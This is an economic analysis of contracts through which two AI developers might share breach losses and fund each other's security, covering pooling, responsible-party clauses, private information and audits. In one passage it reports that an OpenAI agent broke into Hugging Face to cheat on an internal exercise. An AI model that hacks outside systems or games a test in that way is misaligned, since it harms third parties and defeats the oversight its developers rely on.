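Talks between A and B would most resemble the experimental case with free offers and one high fallback. An equal split of their combined cost would leave B paying 159, when it pays only 92 alone, so neither side could seriously propose it. If A believed B's threat to spend nothing, 87% of the theoretical response would raise the payment by about 7 instead of 8. Companies might respond more fully than students dividing £10, because they have more at stake and can hire advisers. But their negotiators may know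 each other, which could weaken the response. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which people bargaining face to face often split the money equally, even when one of them could have had about 80% of it by refusing.

A and B might settle on some other simple rule, such as A paying half the cost of B's safeguards, which would be 25, close to the calculated payment of 24. Under the legal floor, however, A would pay at most 10, so if B insisted on half, there would be no contract. Such failures are common in the laboratory. Even with free offers, 20% of the pairs in the 2017 experiment failed to agree, although every pair had something to gain.

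## Writing the loss-sharing clause

A payment alone doesn't make B careful, since B could take the money and return to its old security budget. The rest of this section assumes that neither developer can see what the other spends on safeguards. Each will then spend whatever is best for itself, given the losses it would bear, so the loss-sharing clause is the only part of the contract that affects security.

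With the cost curve in the example, a developer that would bear *x* after a breach of its own systems cuts its chance of a breach by *x*/10,000. The pair reaches the joint optimum only if *x* equals the pair's total loss from that breach. If the developer bears less, the pair's combined cost rises by the square of the shortfall divided by 20,000.

### Pooling or compensation

Under an equal pooling clause, A and B each pay half of every loss. A breach at A costs the pair 1,200, so A bears 600 instead of 1,000 and takes much less care. A breach at B costs the pair 1,000, so B bears 500 instead of 400 and takes slightly more care. The combined cost is 348.5, compared with 338 without a contract.

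Changing the proportions hardly helps. If A bears a share *s* of every loss, then *a* = 0.12*s* and *b* = 0.10(1 − *s*), so raising *s* makes A more careful but B less careful. The best fixed split, with A bearing about 59%, still costs 347.5.

A responsible-party clause works because who pays depends on which developer was breached. After a breach at A, A bears its own loss of 1,000 and pays B 200. After a breach at B, B bears its own loss of 400 and pays A 600. Because each developer faces the whole loss from its own breach, it chooses the efficient level of safeguards without anyone having to check them.

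| Clause | *a* | *b* | A's expected cost | B's expected cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.10 | 0.04 | 246 | 92 | 338 |
| Equal pooling | 0.06 | 0.05 | 177 | 171.5 | 348.5 |
| Best fixed split | 0.071 | 0.041 | 210.4 | 137.1 | 347.5 |
| Responsible party | 0.12 | 0.10 | 168 | 150 | 318 |

These costs exclude any upfront payment. A must pay B 68 upfront to reach the bargained costs of 236 and 82. That is 44 more than the earlier payment of 24, because A now expects to receive 60 a year in compensation from B and to pay B only 16.

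The loss clause sets the incentives, and the upfront payment divides the gains between the developers. Under the loss clause, B no longer profits from cheating, because going back to *b* = 0.04 would save it 42 on safeguards but add 60 to its expected losses.

Pooling does worse as the group grows. With six equal members, a developer would bear only a sixth of the losses from its own breach. A pool makes a developer more careful only if the developer would otherwise bear less than its pooled share, as B would.

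### Defining who pays, and how much

Courts would not necessarily reach the same result without a contract. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, explains that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, even if the company had hired and trained that employee carefully. Because AI systems are not employees or legal persons, a plaintiff would probably have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. Weil thinks this could be hard, since OpenAI holds most of the evidence and nobody has settled what reasonable care in testing a frontier model requires. An advocacy group sued OpenAI in September 2026, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

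A contract can avoid this dispute by making the responsible developer pay whether or not it was careless. (Weil wants the law to do something similar, by treating developers like keepers of wild animals.) A clause that required proof of carelessness would depend on spending that A and B can't observe.

The clause also needs to define the responsible party carefully. "The developer that suffered the breach" works for A and B, but in July it would have made Hugging Face the responsible party. For attacks by a developer's own agents, the clause should name the developer that was running the agents.

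It also matters whether B pays A's actual loss or a sum fixed in advance. If B pays the actual loss, A has little reason to limit the damage and good reason to exaggerate it. With a fixed payment of 600, A keeps anything it saves by responding quickly, and the two don't have to argue about how many customers A would otherwise have had. The sum need not be very accurate, because a wrong estimate of A's loss does little harm here, as in the spending plan.

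Shipowners' mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, use a different safeguard, the "pay to be paid" rule. A member can claim only money it has already paid out (Faure and Nieuwesteeg, 2018, *The law and economics of cyber risk pooling*). This would work for A's incident-response bills but not for its lost sales.

### Breaches nobody can trace

Hugging Face's own analysis of the intrusion did not identify the model responsible. The company learned which model it was five days after announcing the intrusion, when OpenAI came forward. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* dates the start of the breach to around 11 July and OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July. It advises companies to include both compensation and duties to cooperate after an incident in their contracts.

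A responsible-party clause on its own would discourage such honesty. If coming forward costs B 600, and A has a 25% chance of finding out anyway, B gains by staying silent unless getting caught would cost it at least 2,400. The contract therefore needs a large surcharge for concealment or a discount for prompt reporting, as well as a duty to preserve logs.

A loss-sharing contract can achieve most of its savings even when tracing is imperfect. Suppose investigators can prove where a loss came from only half the time, and each developer otherwise bears its own losses. Then *a* is 0.11, *b* is 0.07 and the combined cost is 323, so the contract saves 15 of the possible 20. Doubling the compensation in the cases they can prove would save the other 5, provided that the developers could afford it and a court didn't strike it down as a penalty.

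If nobody can ever tell where a loss began, the clause can only divide up the total. (In the example, the developers could identify the source from totals of 1,200 and 1,000, but real losses vary too much for that.) Holmström (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that dividing a total among team members cannot give all of them efficient incentives if their shares have to add up to that total. To be careful enough, A and B must each bear a whole dollar of every extra dollar lost, but budget balance means they bear only one dollar between them. That leaves them with a pooling clause, and even the best one costs 347.5, so they would do better not to share losses at all.

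Holmström's solution gives up budget balance by bringing in an outside party. A and B would each pay the full amount of every loss, and the outsider would keep the surplus. At the joint optimum, the pair's losses average 196 a year, so the outsider would collect that much on average and could pay the developers the same amount upfront for the role.

The outsider, however, profits from breaches. If B cut its risk by nine points instead of ten, it would save 9.5 on safeguards and pay 10 more in losses, so it would lose only 0.5 overall. The outsider would gain 10, so it could easily bribe B to do this. A and B would also have a reason to hide losses from the outsider and settle privately.

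Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's solution does not generally work if the members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which fines all but one member after a bad result and gives the fines to the member spared, so the money can stay within the group. Risk-averse members fear the fine more than they value the chance of collecting it. For A and B, who are risk-neutral, the expected fine and expected gain would cancel out, and a general counsel would be very unlikely to approve the contract anyway.

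Better evidence is a more practical remedy. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a contract can usually be efficient with balanced payments if it uses enough separate measurements of the outcome. A team of two members who each make one choice usually needs three measurements, while two are enough for a team of three or more. A and B, however, need only two, whether A was breached and whether B was, because each breach depends on only one developer's spending. Better logs and forensic work could therefore be among the more valuable items in a joint spending plan.

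### Losses that either developer could have prevented

Holmström's problem can arise even when everyone knows exactly what happened. Either OpenAI or Hugging Face might have prevented the July intrusion. If OpenAI had to cover all the losses, Hugging Face would have less reason to protect itself.

Suppose two developers face a 20% chance of an incident that would cost them a combined 800, and each can reduce that chance on the usual cost curve. The efficient plan is for each to remove eight percentage points. If one developer bears the whole loss, it removes eight points and the other removes none, which gives the pair half of the possible gain. If they split the loss equally, each removes four points and the pair gets three-quarters of the possible gain.

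A and B could therefore use compensation for breaches that only one of them could have prevented, and split the losses equally when prevention depended on both. They would have to agree beforehand which types of incident fall under each rule, since after a breach each would want the rule that cost it less.

### A developer that can't pay

A responsible-party clause raises B's loss from a breach from 400 to 1,000. If B can bear only 700, A gets 300 of the 600 it is owed. B ignores the part it can't pay, so *b* falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and the combined cost rises from 318 to 322.5. A also expects less compensation, so the upfront payment that divides the gain equally falls from 68 to about 31.

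The same thing has happened in supply chains. Carmakers ended up covering part of the cost of recalling Takata's defective airbags after Takata filed for bankruptcy, according to *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks which AI developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. Based on their mid-2025 finances, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, unless the news scared off their investors. Those finances are now out of date, but the need to raise money right after a disaster is still a good reason to ask for financial security in advance.

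Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. He suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. If he is right, a responsible-party clause may have less effect on a developer racing to release a model than one would expect from the figures for B.

A and B could reduce the problem in several ways:

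- **Pay B later.** A could hold back the payment until the end of the year and keep it if B suffers a breach. An equal division would then require a payment of about 36, which B would stand to lose on top of its 700. This recovers about 1 of the 4.5.
- **Require insurance or a guarantee.** Insurance helps A get its money, but it makes B careful only if the premium depends on B's security. A guarantee from B's parent company gives the parent a reason to watch B.
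- **Lend B the difference.** A could accept the missing 300 over several years. If B expects to survive and repay all of it, a breach again costs B 1,000 and *b* returns to 0.10. If B thinks it has only a 50% chance of repaying, *b* is 0.085.

Existing arrangements for sharing the risks of offshore oil drilling use something like the loan. Faure and Nieuwesteeg report that an operator may have to repay part of what it receives, usually over five years. Critics complain that this isn't full support, but it spreads the cost over time without passing all of it to the other members. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) suggests similar loans for a pool created by law.

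### When developers would choose a pool

Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, studied firms that can add a risk pool to ordinary cyber insurance. They found that a pool can stop firms from investing too much in security when their investments have negative externalities, but that firms have no incentive to adopt one when the externalities are positive. Zhao and colleagues' 2009 conference version reached the same conclusion about adoption.

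The externality in this condition is the effect of one firm's safeguards on the other firms' security. It is positive if B becomes safer when A improves its security, and negative if B becomes less safe, as when attackers who can't get into A turn to B. A breach at A hurts B in both cases, so that harm doesn't determine the sign.

A separate example shows why it matters whether one developer's security raises or lowers the other's risk. Two identical developers each lose 1,000 from a breach of their own systems and nothing from a breach of the other's. Each starts with a 20% breach risk and has the usual cost curve. Each percentage point that a developer cuts from its own risk adds 0.4 points to the other developer's risk in the first case and removes 0.4 points in the second. Under the pool, each developer pays 29% of the other's losses.

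| | Safeguards redirect attacks | Safeguards protect both |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction for the pair | 6 points each | 14 points each |
| Reduction without a pool | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reduction with the pool | 6 points | 8.3 points |
| Each developer's cost without a pool | 190 | 110 |
| Each developer's cost with the pool | 182 | 118 |

The pool lowers spending in both cases, because each developer bears less of its own losses. This helps if safeguards redirect attacks, since the two were overspending to stay ahead of each other. If safeguards protect both, the developers were already spending too little, and the pool makes the shortfall worse. The pool also gives each a stake in the other's safety, but this incentive is weaker than the one it removes. Under the pool, one point of extra safety saves a developer 2.9 less on its own losses and only 1.2 more on the other's.

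A and B resemble the second case, because A's safeguards lower B's expected losses. They would be right to reject a pool, as the total of 348.5 shows. But pooling could help two developers if a breach at either one hurt the other more, as a breach at B hurts A more than B. If each lost 300 in its own breach and cost the other 700, an equal pool would raise the reduction from three points to five, still short of the efficient reduction of ten.

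The negative case probably arises for AI developers when a thief would accept any frontier model. Developers could reasonably pool losses from these thefts and use a responsible-party clause for other losses. But the pool saves them money by reducing their spending on security, and some of that spending may have been protecting other people.

Zhao and colleagues also considered having one security company protect several firms. Because it is responsible for all of them, it considers how protecting one affects the others, for better or worse. In the 2013 paper, all the firms choose to outsource only if there are few of them, which is true of frontier developers. The conference version adds that a profit-seeking provider may not want to serve every firm, even if it has a monopoly. A bigger obstacle for AI developers would be having to give one outside company access to all their weights.

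### When compensation makes developers too careful

In the running example, losses add up, so the responsible-party clause gets the incentives exactly right. If a loss can happen only once, the clause makes them too strong. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, give the example of two apartments where a fire in one always spreads to the other. Under what they call at-fault insurance, an owner's policy also covers damage the owner's fire does next door, and the premium reflects this.

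If fires start in both apartments, each owner pays for the damage to their own apartment. If the first owner had prevented their fire, the neighbour's fire would still have burned the first owner's apartment, but the neighbour would have had to pay for it. Prevention therefore saves the first owner money even when it prevents no damage, so both owners spend too much on it.

The excess protection under the at-fault rule can be small. With the cost curve used for A and B and a loss of 500 per apartment, the efficient reduction is 8.9 points. Owners choose 4.2 points if each pays only for their own apartment, and 9.5 points under the at-fault rule, which captures 98% of the possible gain. Kunreuther and Muermann find that the at-fault rule can do worse than ordinary insurance when the efficient level of protection is so low that fires remain likely.

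The excess spending can also be large. Gudmundsson and colleagues study a supply chain in which one firm's failure makes every later firm fail too. Under the obvious rule, the firm that failed first pays for all the losses. The researchers construct a case in which nearly all of the loss falls at the end of the chain and each firm spends almost that much to avoid failing first. Ten firms would together spend nearly ten times what they stood to lose. The later firms would also prefer an earlier one to fail, since it would then pay for everything.

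They would charge the first firm only for the net harm it causes, leaving out losses that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a cloud provider's failure costs a developer 200 and causes the developer to fail its customers, who lose another 600. If a developer with efficient safeguards would have failed those customers 10% of the time anyway, the provider should pay 200 + 0.9 × 600 = 740. The developer pays the other 60, even though it didn't start the failure.

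This rule makes every firm invest efficiently even if no one observes the investments. But everyone must know the losses and how well each firm's safeguards work to calculate the 10%. In Bakshi and Kleindorfer's two-firm model, the supplier may be secretly unsafe, and the firms bargain over a contract without this shared knowledge.

Companies sometimes share a loss that one of them caused. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention that Sanyo and Lenovo split the cost of recalling laptop batteries in 2007, although the faulty design was Sanyo's. They also cite earlier research suggesting that sharing recall costs can improve both quality and profits.

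A contract between AI developers would need the net-harm correction mainly for chains of this kind, or for a permanent ban that two developers could each have triggered. The correction would change nothing for A and B.

### Risk aversion, deductibles and caps

If developers were always risk-neutral and could always pay, A and B would have no reason to pool any loss they could trace. But a real company in B's position might hate the clause. Compared with having no safeguards, no losses and no contract, B would be 18 better off in a year without a breach and 982 worse off in a year with one.

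*Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on loss-sharing at financial exchanges, explains that when others can't observe how careful a party is, nobody can fully insure that party and also keep its incentive to be careful strong. The best contract is therefore a compromise between the two.

Suppose B dislikes risk enough to treat a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as a certain cost of 118 instead of 100, and that this extra cost is proportional to the variance of its losses. A is still risk-neutral. Counting B's dislike of risk, the combined cost of breaches at B and the safeguards against them is 166.7 if B bears the whole 1,000 and 167.0 if it bears half. The cost is lowest, at 162.9, when B bears about 750. B would then choose *b* = 0.084, more than the 0.075 that a risk-neutral developer bearing the same amount would choose, because disliking risk also makes B more careful.

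So even a fairly cautious developer should bear most of the loss from its own breach. The developers can arrange this in several ways, and their effects differ when losses vary in size.

| Term | How it works | What it does to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | The responsible developer bears losses up to a limit, and the group shares the rest | Strong reason to prevent a breach, weak reason to contain a large one |
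| Proportional share | The responsible developer bears, say, 75% of every loss | Some reason to do both |
| Cap | The others' compensation stops at a fixed amount | Protects the payer from ruin, but weakens its reason to prevent the largest losses |
| Risk-based contributions | Riskier members pay more into the pool | Rewards better safeguards, if the group can measure them |

A cap has the same effect on incentives as being unable to pay. If the contract limits B's total burden to 700, *b* is 0.07 and the combined cost is 322.5 again. But a planned cap is less disruptive than a bankruptcy, and A can allow for it in the upfront payment.

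Kunreuther and Muermann show that a compulsory deductible can improve matters even when insurers can see how careful their customers are. Without one, customers buy full insurance and ignore the risk they pose to each other. Bearing part of the loss makes them more careful, which protects other customers too. The deductible has to be compulsory because a competing insurer could otherwise attract customers by offering full cover. The deductible has the opposite effect if each customer in a pair has more than about a 29% chance of starting a loss, which makes a loss somewhere in the pair more likely than not. Frontier developers are presumably below that level for serious breaches.

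P&I clubs combine several of these terms. In 2018, according to Faure and Nieuwesteeg, 13 clubs insured about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club bore the first $8 million of a claim, all the clubs shared the part between $8 million and $60 million, and reinsurance covered the rest, up to about $3 billion. Oil pollution claims were capped at about $1 billion. Developers could copy this layering by bearing losses from ordinary incidents individually and sharing only losses that might bankrupt a member.

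Pools also have an advantage over insurance when a risk is new. An insurer has to estimate the probability of a loss to set a premium, but members of a pool can agree to split losses after they occur without knowing the probability, as long as they believe they face similar risks. Faure and Nieuwesteeg argue that members may also understand each other's technology better than an insurer would, and have a reason to watch each other. But members similar enough to understand and monitor each other well often use the same software, so one flaw could hit all of them in the same year, when none could afford to help the rest.

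Kunreuther and Muermann describe the factory mutuals of nineteenth-century New England, which made monitoring a condition of coverage. They inspected factories before and after insuring them, lowered premiums for those that took precautions, and cancelled the policies of bad risks. One mutual insured only buildings with automatic sprinklers. A pool of AI developers could similarly refuse to cover a member's breach if that member had ignored an agreed safeguard.

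The offshore oil pools show the problem with contributions that vary too little with risk. They paid up to $300 million per claim, with a deductible of at least $10 million, but large operators such as BP and Shell disliked them. Faure and Nieuwesteeg illustrate the complaint with a safe operator paying $30,000 and a risky one paying $60,000. The extra $30,000 is too little to make the risky operator more careful when a single accident can cost hundreds of millions. The large companies also feared becoming guarantors for the small ones. A would object to any pool with B for the same reason unless B's contribution reflected its real chance of a breach, which B knows better than A does.

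## Contracting when a developer's security is private information

B knows better than A how likely a breach at B is and what it would cost to reduce that risk. So far we have assumed that A knows B's cost curve, so the two could work out that A should pay 24. Suppose instead that B's costs are private information, known only to B.

This example has a single upgrade, which would raise B's risk reduction, *r*, from 0.04 to 0.10 while A's safeguards stay the same. The six-point cut in B's chance of a breach is still worth 36 to A and 24 to B. But B's extra spending is now either 30 or 54, instead of the earlier 42, so its net cost is either 6 or 30. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks the two are equally likely.

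The upgrade is worth doing in either case. It leaves the pair 30 better off if B's cost is low and 6 better off if it is high, an average of 18.

### One offer

Suppose A makes a single offer to pay for the upgrade, and B can only accept or refuse. If A offers just over 6, a low-cost B accepts and a high-cost B refuses, so A gains about 30 half the time, or about 15 on average. If A offers just over 30, B always accepts, but A gains only about 6. A therefore makes the lower offer, and half the time the upgrade doesn't happen.

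A dislikes the higher offer because a low-cost B would take it too and keep 24 more than it needed. That 24 is an information rent, the extra gain a party gets from its private information. A would accept the rent only if it thought the chance that B had low costs was less than 20%.

A perfect audit beforehand would let A offer exactly 6 or 30, as needed, and gain 18 on average. The audit is therefore worth at most 3 to A, and that assumes A can still dictate the price. If the audit led the two developers to split the gain equally, A would gain only 9 on average and would be better off without the audit.

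Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2015), in *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games*, study single offers in cases where harm runs in one direction, as from a steel mill to a laundry. Take a version of one of their examples in which the mill's present method is worth 100 to it. A cleaner method is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to the mill, which alone knows the figure, and 100 to the laundry. The laundry does best by offering 50, and the mill accepts half the time. On average they gain 37.5 of a possible 50. (The published formula gives 25, because it treats the mills that accept as average, when they are the ones that lose least by switching.)

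An offer like this works only if it is final. Once B has refused an offer of 6, A knows that B's cost is high and would gain 6 by then offering 30. A low-cost B that foresees this will refuse the first offer too. If A can revise its offer quickly and as often as it likes, its expected gain falls from 15 towards the 6 it would get by offering 30 at once. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore need a broker to prevent counteroffers. Two developers that deal with each other regularly would struggle to convince each other that any offer was final.

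### The Harsanyi–Selten solution

In 1972 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's rule to parties with private information. They treat a low-cost B and a high-cost B as if they were separate bargainers, and weight each by its probability. For this upgrade, the rule is to maximise

(A's gain) × (low-cost B's gain)<sup>½</sup> × (high-cost B's gain)<sup>½</sup>

The choice is limited to incentive-compatible contracts, in which B does at least as well by reporting its costs truthfully as by lying. The rule needs this limit because a low-cost B would otherwise lie. If A asked B for its cost and split the gain equally, A would pay 21 if B reported a low cost and 33 if it reported a high one, so every B would report a high cost.

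Under the solution, a low-cost B upgrades and receives 16. A high-cost B receives 11 on average, but a lottery gives it only a one-in-six chance of having to upgrade. This compares with the simpler methods as follows:

| Method | Chance of the upgrade | A's gain | Low-cost B's gain | High-cost B's gain | Pair's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A offers 6, once | 50% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A offers 30, once | 100% | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
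| Harsanyi–Selten solution | 58% | 7.5 | 10 | 6 | 15.5 |
| Perfect audit, then A's offer | 100% | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Perfect audit, then an equal split | 100% | 9 | 15 | 3 | 18 |

The solution reduces the gain somewhat so that both kinds of B get something. Few boards would agree to pay a rival 11 for an upgrade that will probably not happen, so the solution is more useful as a standard of fairness than as a draft contract.

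The solution also requires A and B to agree on the odds, since the probabilities appear as exponents. They might well disagree about how often a developer like B has low costs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses a version of the solution for agents that can't communicate and don't know each other's values, but it assumes that everyone starts from the same odds and leaves relaxing this assumption to later work.

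Treutlein considers the Bayesian Nash equilibrium a natural option for the disagreement point. In this equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself given its beliefs about the others. Using this equilibrium makes no difference to A's budget here, because A spends 50 when acting alone, whatever B's costs are. It would matter if a loss could happen only once, because a developer that wrongly believed its rival's security was poor might then go without protection.

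### A retailer and its supplier

Bakshi and Kleindorfer apply the Harsanyi–Selten approach to a supply chain, which makes their model the closest formal one to a contract between A and B. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe the model's two firms as a retailer and an upstream supplier that is either "safe" or "unsafe". Only the supplier knows its type. If the talks fail, each firm invests for its own benefit and they divide any loss in shares fixed beforehand. The retailer must then invest without knowing the supplier's type.

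If the talks succeed, the firms sign an incentive-compatible contract under which both invest efficiently and gain equally. The result requires an interior solution, meaning that the efficient investment lies between nothing and the most a firm could do. Bakshi and Kleindorfer think this is almost certain in practice. The condition matters because a contract influences a firm by changing how much it stands to lose, and a firm that has already bought every available safeguard can't respond by buying more. The upgrade at B is all or nothing, so it falls outside their result. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* that the model also uses one particular formula for the chance of a disruption, and other formulas might give a different answer.

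An inherently safer supplier earns an information rent because it can pretend to be unsafe and get the terms an unsafe supplier would need to sign, which are better than the terms it needs itself. B has the same reason to tell A that its security is difficult and expensive to improve. It also has reason to tell its customers and its insurer the opposite, so A should ask to see what B told them.

Bakshi and Kleindorfer also identify a special case of the contract that is robust to moral hazard. The responsible-party clause can make A and B's contract robust in the same way. B would bear the full 1,000 after a breach, so the upgrade would save it 60, which is more than the upgrade costs, whether that is 30 or 54. B would therefore upgrade in either case, even though A doesn't know B's costs.

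A's ignorance of B's cost then affects only how much A must pay B to sign. Signing the clause and upgrading would cost a low-cost B 66 and a high-cost B 90, and would relieve A of an expected loss of 96. If A pays 90 upfront, both types sign, A gains 6, and a low-cost B earns a rent of 24. If A pays 66, only a low-cost B signs, and A gains 15 on average. These gains are the same as with the two single offers, so the clause removes the need to monitor B but does not eliminate the rent.

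### If the partners are rivals

A retailer and a supplier trade with each other, so they can build a security payment into the price of the goods, and each normally wants the other to stay in business. A and B instead sell to the same customers, so A might gain something from a breach at B. If the breach would bring A customers worth 200, A's loss falls from 600 to 400, and the upgrade is worth 24 to A instead of 36. A would then refuse to pay the 30 that the upgrade costs a high-cost B, and would be right to refuse, because the upgrade would cost the pair more than it saved.

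Only A knows how many customers it expects to win, so both sides now have private information. A has a reason to say that the upgrade is worth only 24 to it, and B has a reason to say that the upgrade costs 30. If both do this, they will conclude that no deal is worthwhile, although a deal would produce a gain in three of the four possible combinations of value and cost.

To prevent this, a contract must leave each party at least as much as it could get by lying. Suppose 24 and 36 are equally likely for A, and 6 and 30 are equally likely for B. The rents needed to keep both honest then average 9, while the available gain averages 13.5. An efficient contract is therefore possible, but the rents use up two-thirds of the gain, which limits how the parties can divide it.

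### When no contract can be efficient

The rents are larger relative to the gain when the private information is finer. Suppose the upgrade's value to A and its net cost to B are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 40. The upgrade would then be worthwhile half the time, and the pair would gain 6.7 on average if both told the truth.

The contract can keep A honest by charging it only B's actual cost, so that A never saves money by understating what the upgrade is worth. It can keep B honest by paying it the upgrade's full value to A, so that B never earns more by overstating its cost. But then each of them receives the whole gain, for a total of 13.3, when the upgrade creates only 6.7. An entry fee can't make up the difference, because an A that places almost no value on the upgrade, or a B with a cost close to 40, expects to gain almost nothing from the contract and would refuse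 to pay the fee.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no clever solution. Abeliuk and colleagues set out the conditions. A buyer and a seller each know their own valuation and have only a probability distribution for the other's. Both distributions are continuous, and their ranges overlap, so the parties can't be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. No contract can then do all of the following:

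- make the trade happen exactly when it should
- give both parties a reason to tell the truth
- keep the payments between them summing to zero
- leave each party willing to take part once it knows its own valuation

Abeliuk and colleagues prove that the same holds when only one developer's breaches harm the other, so A and B would have the same problem even if breaches at A had no effect on B.

The theorem rules out full efficiency, but the parties may still come close. Chatterjee and Samuelson proposed a procedure in which each side submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at a price in between. With the trade price halfway between the two, there is an equilibrium in which A understates its value and B usually overstates its cost. The upgrade then goes ahead only if its value exceeds its cost by at least 10, so an upgrade worth 36 to A that costs B 30 doesn't happen.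 Together they gain 5.6 on average out of a possible 6.7, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure does better in this case. But the upgrade happens only 28% of the time, although it would be worthwhile 50% of the time.

Bakshi and Kleindorfer's efficient contract is compatible with the theorem because only the supplier has private information, and the supplier can be one of only two types. A and B could avoid the theorem in this way or in other ways, but each has a drawback.

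| Condition of the theorem | How A and B might avoid it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Both have private information | A proves what the upgrade is worth to it, and the contract makes that the price | B upgrades exactly when it should, but keeps the whole gain |
| Either can withdraw after learning its own valuation | They sign before B knows its costs | B may turn out to have signed at a loss |
| Payments sum to zero | A government or an industry fund adds money | It would have to add 6.7 per contract on average in the example above |
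| The parties can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile | They cover only upgrades that are certain to be worthwhile | They miss other upgrades that would have been worthwhile |

Standard mechanisms involve the same trade-offs. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which pays each party the benefit its report brings to the other, may need outside money. A mechanism by d'Aspremont, Gérard-Varet and Arrow keeps all payments between the parties, but may leave one of them worse off than if it had stayed out.

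Signing early looks like the best option for AI developers. In the original example, where the upgrade is known to be worth 36 to A, they could agree on a price of 27 before B has worked out its costs, and each would expect to gain 9. B would lose 3 if its cost turned out to be 30, so the contract would have to be binding even then. This could work for the safeguards around a model that B hasn't trained yet, because B doesn't know how hard that model will be to protect, but it is too late for systems that B has run for years.

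Private information can even help in larger groups. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) found in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* that firms have less opportunity to free ride when they can't see each other's costs and precautions.

### Letting B choose from a menu

A can also offer B several contracts and let B choose one. This doesn't help A if the upgrade is all or nothing, because A can't do better than a single final offer of 6. It can help if B can do part of the upgrade.

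Suppose the first of the six points comes from stricter login rules, at a net cost of 1 to a low-cost B and 2 to a high-cost B. The other five points together cost them 5 and 28, respectively. Each point is still worth 6 to A. A lets B choose between 7 for all six points and 2 for the first alone. A low-cost B gains 1 either way, so a payment slightly above 7 will persuade it to do all six. A high-cost B would lose 23 by doing all six, so it does only the first. A gains 29 from a low-cost B and 4 from a high-cost B, or 16.5 on average, compared with 15 from the single offer.

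Under this menu, a high-cost B does five fewer points than it should, since those points would cost it 28 and are worth 30 to A. A deliberately gives up this gain of 2 because it would have to pay a high-cost B 30 for all six points, and a low-cost B would then ask for 30 as well.

A menu can also test what B says about its risk. Suppose B says it has a 10% chance of a breach, and A suspects it is really 22%. A could offer B an extra 60 upfront in return for a promise to pay A 600 after a breach. B would break even if its risk were 10% but lose 72 on average if it were 22%. A refusal would be a reason to doubt B's figure, but not proof that it was false, because a safe developer might also refuse if it feared a large loss. Acceptance would mean little if B couldn't pay the 600.

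A can learn about B's costs from the contract B chooses and use that information when they renew. If B shows this year that its costs are low, A will offer it less for the next upgrade. A low-cost B may therefore choose the small contract now to protect its later rents. Fixing the menu's prices for several years would reduce this incentive, but A would have to resist using what it had learned.

### Audits

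A should pay at most 3 to audit B before making a final offer, or at most 1.5 if the menu is in place. Auditing only some of B's claims makes much better use of the money.

For example, A could pay 6 if B reports a low cost and 30 if B reports a high cost, and audit a quarter of the high reports at random. If the auditor finds a lie, B gets only 6 and owes a penalty. A low-cost B that lied would gain 24 three times out of four, so the penalty would have to be at least 72 to deter lying. A would then audit one contract in eight on average, and would benefit overall as long as each audit cost less than 24.

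This assumes that auditors don't make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one in ten honest high-cost reports to be lies, a high-cost B would expect to lose 2.4 by signing, and A would have to pay B roughly that much more. Some costs are also hard for an auditor to observe. For example, restricting access to the model weights slows research, and B's own researchers are the best judges of how much.

Audits can also check B's spending after it signs. Bakshi and Kleindorfer examine how auditing can reinforce the incentive to invest. A needs these checks less under a responsible-party clause, unless B is too poor to pay the full compensation. In that case, it would be worth spending most of the audit budget on checking B's safeguards and accepting some uncertainty about their cost.

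The biggest drawback of an audit is that it produces a list of B's weaknesses, which would be very useful to an attacker. Each percentage point added to B's chance of a breach costs the pair 10 on average. The audit is worth 3, so it would do more harm than good if a leak or a careless auditor raised that chance by more than 0.3 points. A developer that admits to a weak network may well attract attackers, whereas a supplier that admits its warehouse could flood doesn't make a flood more likely.

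A might also misuse the information. It could tell B's customers about the weaknesses, or guess B's research plans from which systems B guards most closely. A third-party auditor is therefore much better than A's own staff, and should report only the information used in the contract, such as whether B's cost is closer to 6 or 30.

B could volunteer the evidence instead. If A shared the gain, a high-cost B would have a reason to prove its costs, and A could treat silence as a sign of low costs. But security may be expensive for B because its systems are old and have many vulnerabilities. B might then stay silent to avoid revealing them, and A would mistake it for a low-cost developer and offer it 6.

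### Disclosure inside secure hardware

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for one party to examine another's secret without being able to keep it. In its example, an inventor can't sell an idea without describing it to an investor, who could then steal it. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even its operator from reading what is inside. The agents examine the invention and bargain over it using Nash's rule. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

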